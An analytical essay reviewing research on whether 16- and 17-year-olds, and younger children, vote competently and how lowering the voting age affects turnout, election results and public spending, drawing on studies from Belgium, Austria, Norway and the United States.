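A Belgian study compared teenagers with their parents. In October 2018 the city of Ghent invited all its 16- and 17-year-olds to vote online in a mock election, held alongside the real council election and using the same ballot. For *Are 16-year-Olds Able to Cast a Congruent Vote*, Stiers, Hooghe and Goubin then sent questionnaires to young residents and asked them to pass a copy to their parents. The teenagers were on average 1.18 points from their parties, and the parents were 0.02 points further away. Allowing for sampling error, the true difference is probably less than a fifth of a point either way.

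Random choice gives a baseline for those distances. The parents placed the six main parties at about 1.6, 2.7, 5.2, 6.1, 7.6 and 8.9. A voter at 5 who picked one of the six at random would be about 2.2 points from her party on average, and a voter near either end of the scale would be farther away. Both generations therefore did much better than chance.

The teenagers were about as close to their parties as their parents were to theirs, although they answered an average of 2.9 of five factual questions correctly and their parents answered 4.0. Each extra correct answer brought a voter only about 0.09 points closer to her party, so the knowledge gap made little difference.

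Other features of the study probably made the teenagers look better than they are. Only 18 percent of those invited took part in the mock election, and only 22 percent of the young people who received the questionnaire returned it. The families who replied were better off and better educated than most, and Ghent's schools had spent the previous weeks telling pupils about the election. Stiers and colleagues reply that keen teenagers from comfortable homes are also the most likely to vote in a real election.

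Later studies mostly agree with these two. *What happens when the voting age is lowered to 16* (Aichholzer and Kritzinger, 2020) reviewed a decade of Austrian evidence, and Stephanopoulos quotes it as finding no "consistent pattern" of differences between the quality of adolescents' votes and that of slightly older first-time voters. According to Stiers and colleagues, Johann and Mayer's 2013 survey in Austria found that 16- and 17-year-olds knew fewer names and figures than older people but could still place the parties from left to right. Austrians that age had been allowed to vote for six years by then, so having the vote doesn't seem to have closed the gap in factual knowledge.

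Two studies from 2025 extend the comparison to other countries. *Are 16-year-olds mature enough to vote* used surveys made between 2014 and 2023 in Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador and Nicaragua. On average, 16- and 17-year-olds were about as politically mature as 18- and 19-year-olds and most older voters, though maturity varied widely among people of the same age. *Sweet Sixteen*, from the Centre for Democracy Aarau, surveyed about 4,000 citizens aged 16 to 25 in spring 2023 in Switzerland, where the national voting age is 18. The 16- and 17-year-olds were as interested in politics and as confident in their political abilities as the young adults. But the survey included nobody over 25, so it doesn't show whether either group matches older adults.

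Norway is an exception. The political scientist Johannes Bergh found that 16- and 17-year-olds in its 2011 trial of voting at 16 were less interested in politics than slightly older first-time voters. Older adults may not always compare well with young voters, though. Fishkin, citing research by Lau and Redlawsk, writes that many of the mental tools people use to choose a candidate decline with age.

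### What a close match leaves out

A vote can match the voter's views and still be a mistake. Suppose a boy who wants safer streets believes a false report that new cycle lanes have doubled the number of accidents, and votes for the party that would remove them. He and the party agree completely, so his distance is zero, but removing the lanes would make the streets more dangerous. If the same report misled thousands of teenagers, a study of this kind would still find that they had voted well.

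People may also choose a party for some other reason and then adopt its opinions, or take both their party and their opinions from their parents. Stiers and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They found no clear link between how often teenagers discussed politics at home and how closely their votes matched their views, which is some evidence against the parental explanation.

Adults make the same kinds of mistakes, so comparing the two age groups may still be fair. But nobody can convert a distance on a left-right scale into a voter's competence, or her chance of picking the candidate who is better for everybody. A teenager and her mother who each stand 1.2 points from their party might both pick the better candidate 60 percent of the time, or 45 percent.

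### Whether they turn out, and keep voting

Researchers studying lower voting ages have looked more at turnout than at the quality of votes. Eichhorn (2025) notes that 16- and 17-year-olds who can vote turn out at higher rates than slightly older people. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust (2025) reports that Austrians and Scots who got the vote at 16 or 17 were still more likely to vote in their twenties than people whose first election was held when the voting age was 18. The Scottish finding comes from a survey of 904 people aged 16 to 31, conducted after the 2021 Scottish Parliament election.

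Twenty local councils in Norway let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in 2011. Statistics Norway followed these voters until the 2019 local elections and found that their turnout was no higher than that of people the same age in earlier elections, in either the short or the long term.

Austria prepared its new voters thoroughly, which may explain part of the difference. According to *Are People More Inclined to Vote at 16 than at 18*, the reform came with an awareness campaign and a greater emphasis on civic education in schools. Confrontations Europe (2026) adds that schools held mock elections before the 2008 vote, and that similar activities before earlier regional elections had raised political interest and turnout. A country that lowered the voting age without this preparation might not get the same result. The German evidence is limited in a different way, because the study that LSE (2022)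 published covers only northern states.

Even when many young people vote, some groups vote much more than others. EACEA's *Youth participation in representative democracy* reports large differences in turnout by social background among the youngest Norwegian voters, and lowering the voting age did not by itself reduce them. A policy meant to give children a voice may therefore mostly give one to those from well-off homes.

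### Whether they lean the same way

It matters whether young people vote alike, because shared errors add up while random ones tend to cancel out. The best-known American evidence comes from two 2018 Pew Research Center surveys, one of teenagers aged 13 to 17 and one of adults. Stephanopoulos uses them to argue that young adults would represent children better than parents. The teenagers' parents mostly belonged to Generation X, born between 1965 and 1980, while Millennials were born between 1981 and 1996.

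| Share who | Teenagers | Millennials | Generation X | Average of four adult generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want government to do more | 70% | 64% | 53% | 51% |
| Think people are causing climate change | 54% | 56% | 48% | 47% |
| Think more racial and ethnic diversity is good for society | 62% | 61% | 52% | 51% |
| Approve of Donald Trump as president | 30% | 29% | 38% | 41% |

The teenagers leaned to the left of most adults but were far from unanimous, and nearly half did not attribute climate change to human activity. Wanting a more active government is a preference, not an error, and the surveys don't show whether the teenagers who want one also hold the same false belief about which candidate would provide it.

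Which way young people lean can change from one generation to the next. Stephanopoulos cites research by Ghitza and Gelman, who found that people form their lasting judgments of presidents between the ages of about 14 and 24, so people of the same age are shaped by the same events. Americans who came of age under Eisenhower or Reagan have voted mostly Republican ever since. Wagner and colleagues report that young voters in Austria are the most likely to support protest parties, such as those of the radical right. The 2018 figures are a dated guide to today's children, because the youngest people in the survey are now about 21. The Up and Up (2025), a newsletter about young Americans, says the assumption that young voters lean left has started to change.

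Many children adopt their parents' politics. When Gallup asked American teenagers in 2004 how their politics compared with their parents', 22 percent said they were more liberal and 7 percent more conservative. When the Walton Foundation asked the same question in 2024, the figures were 23 and 14 percent. In both years most teenagers reported no such difference. But children are often wrong about what their parents think. Fishkin cites a 2015 study by Ojeda and Hatemi, in which about a fifth of children knew their parents' party allegiance and rejected it, while more than a tenth rejected an allegiance they wrongly thought their parents held. Nearly a third of children were therefore deliberately rejecting what they believed to be their parents' politics.

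Ghent's mock election gives the clearest picture of what such voters do with a ballot.

| Party | Real election, all voters | Mock election, ages 16 and 17 | Teenagers in the survey | Their parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Greens | 33.5% | 46.3% | 51.0% | 42.9% |
| Liberals | 25.2% | 16.4% | 17.9% | 21.3% |
| Christian Democrats | 8.8% | 5.3% | 4.3% | 8.1% |
| Nationalists | 12.1% | 10.1% | 8.9% | 9.2% |
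| Extreme right | 7.8% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| Extreme left | 7.1% | 7.2% | 9.3% | 7.6% |

Support for the joint list of Socialists and Greens was 13 points higher among the teenagers than in the whole electorate. Part of that gap comes from their families, because the parents in the survey were also more left-wing than the city as a whole. But the teenagers were still eight points more likely than those parents to choose the joint list.

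A shared leaning of this size has a modest effect on the result. In the Norwegian councils, 16- and 17-year-olds made up 3.3 percent of the enlarged electorate. At that share, and with equal turnout, Ghent's teenagers would have raised the joint list's vote by 0.033 × 12.8, or about 0.4 percentage points. If children aged six and over made up 15 percent of voters and all leaned as the 16-year-olds did, the rise would be 1.9 points. The Norwegian government's *Reduced voting age trials* reports an even smaller effect, because the youngest voters' preferences there did not differ substantially from those of adults.

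Stephanopoulos thinks Britain would probably not have left the European Union if more young people had been able to vote in the 2016 referendum. People under 25 opposed leaving by almost 40 points. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, and each British birth year has about 0.8 million people. If every 16- and 17-year-old had voted and split the same way, they would have cut the lead by 640,000, or about half. Erasing it would have required a voting age of 14 and a turnout of 100 percent. His claim holds only if many more of the young adults who could already vote had also done so.

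### Whether they vote for the long term

The median American voter was 50 years old in the 2020 presidential election and 54 in the 2022 midterms. The median citizen in 2022, counting children, was 37. Stephanopoulos estimates that enfranchising children would make the median voter only about a decade younger, since fewer children than adults would turn out. He compares 45-to-64-year-olds with 30-to-44-year-olds and concludes that the median voter would be roughly ten points more likely to vote Democratic.

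That probably overstates the change, because the voter of median age may not hold the median opinion. A more direct estimate adds the children's votes to the total. About 69 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 chose Joe Biden in 2020, compared with 51 percent of all voters. If children of every age, including babies, had made up 23 percent of the electorate and voted like those young adults, Biden's share would have risen by 0.23 × 18, or about four points.

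Younger adults are more likely than older ones to say they favor some policies with distant benefits. In the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, 67 percent of voters aged 30 to 44 would strengthen enforcement of environmental laws even if that meant fewer jobs, compared with 54 percent of those aged 45 to 64. But a preference for clean air may have little to do with patience, and experiments on patience have given mixed results. Nyhus and Strøm (2023), in *Young Voters and Budget Deficits*, cite a Danish experiment in which people grew more patient with age, at least after middle age, and a British one in which the middle-aged were the most patient and the old were less patient than the young.

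The Norwegian trial can be used to test what governments did, which is rarer than testing what voters say. The government invited every local council to apply, 143 did, and the ministry chose 20. Norway's councils run primary and lower secondary schools, which pupils leave at about 16. Nyhus and Strøm's *School Spending and Extension of the Youth Voting Franchise* (2019) compared how spending changed in the 20 councils with how it changed elsewhere. School spending fell by about 2 percent, though it should have risen if teenagers had voted with younger children in mind. The abstract of the published version, which has the same title, describes the estimates only as pointing toward a fall. The new voters had just left these schools and had nothing more to gain from them, so the economists consider the result consistent with selfish voting.

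A 2023 paper found that having younger voters lowered councils' annual surplus by about 600 kroner (€60) per resident. This is the opposite of what one would expect if teenagers voted to protect their own future from debt.

Both findings seem too large for the number of voters involved. In the model that Nyhus and Strøm use for school spending, a council's budget is a weighted average of what each group of voters wants. If 16- and 17-year-olds were 3.3 percent of voters, they would have to want about 60 percent less school spending than adults did to lower it by 2 percent. To lower the surplus by 600 kroner, they would have to want it about 18,000 kroner lower. Councils' main revenue was about 25,000 kroner per resident, so hardly any teenager can have wanted a change that large.

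Parties may have courted the new voters out of proportion to their numbers. The ministry had also looked for councils that were already working to involve young people, and those councils may have been spending more for other reasons. The surpluses in the two groups began to diverge in 2010, a year before any 16-year-old voted. When Nyhus and Strøm allowed each council its own long-term trend, the estimated fall in the surplus shrank to about 380 kroner, with a margin of error so wide that the true figure could easily be zero. The trial is decent evidence that teenagers did not make councils more generous to schools or more careful with money, but only weak evidence that they made councils' finances worse.

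Evidence from American states points the other way on education. Some states let people register before they turn 18, so they can vote once they do. *Youth enfranchisement, political responsiveness, and education expenditure* (2020) found that these laws raised young people's participation and shifted state spending. In an earlier draft, which Nyhus and Strøm cite, turnout among the young rose by 8.2 percent and spending on higher education by 6 percent. Young Americans were about to use universities, whereas young Norwegians had finished compulsory school. Self-interest would explain both results, so the extra university spending doesn't establish that young voters look further ahead than anyone else.

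Lower voting ages could also change who governs. Science Norway's *Young political candidates are gaining ground* reports that the share of elected candidates who were young rose from 5 to 10 percent when the trial began. Nyhus and Strøm's 2019 draft found no change in the age make-up of the councils, but their later paper reports that young candidates became more likely to win. In Germany, where eleven states had lowered the voting age for some elections, researchers planned to compare local party programs from before and after the change to see whether parties promised more to the young. *Studying politics at the local level in Germany: a tale of missing data* describes the attempt.

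### Younger children

Almost all of this evidence concerns 16- and 17-year-olds. Pew and Gallup surveyed nobody under 13, and the Austrian and Belgian comparisons of vote quality included nobody under 16. Researchers disagree even about 14-year-olds. Fishkin cites Hart and Atkins's survey as evidence that 14-year-olds resemble voters in their twenties in most relevant ways, but Hart and Atkins themselves recommend a voting age of 16.

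We can infer very little about eight-year-olds from a small difference between 16-year-olds and adults. Most girls are close to their adult height at 16, but we couldn't use that to estimate the height of a girl of eight. Runciman would let children vote at six partly because they can mark a ballot, but that ability doesn't show how well they would choose.

Few eight-year-olds could place themselves on a left-right scale, so measuring their competence as voters would need a simpler test. A researcher could ask a child what she most wants for her town, describe two candidates in words she knows, and see which one she picks. If she wants the swimming pool to stay open, for example, one candidate might promise to keep it and the other to build a car park on the site. The share of such children who picked the candidate promising what they wanted would measure their competence on that kind of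 question. That share would probably be lower in a real campaign, where candidates say many things at once and some of them are untrue.
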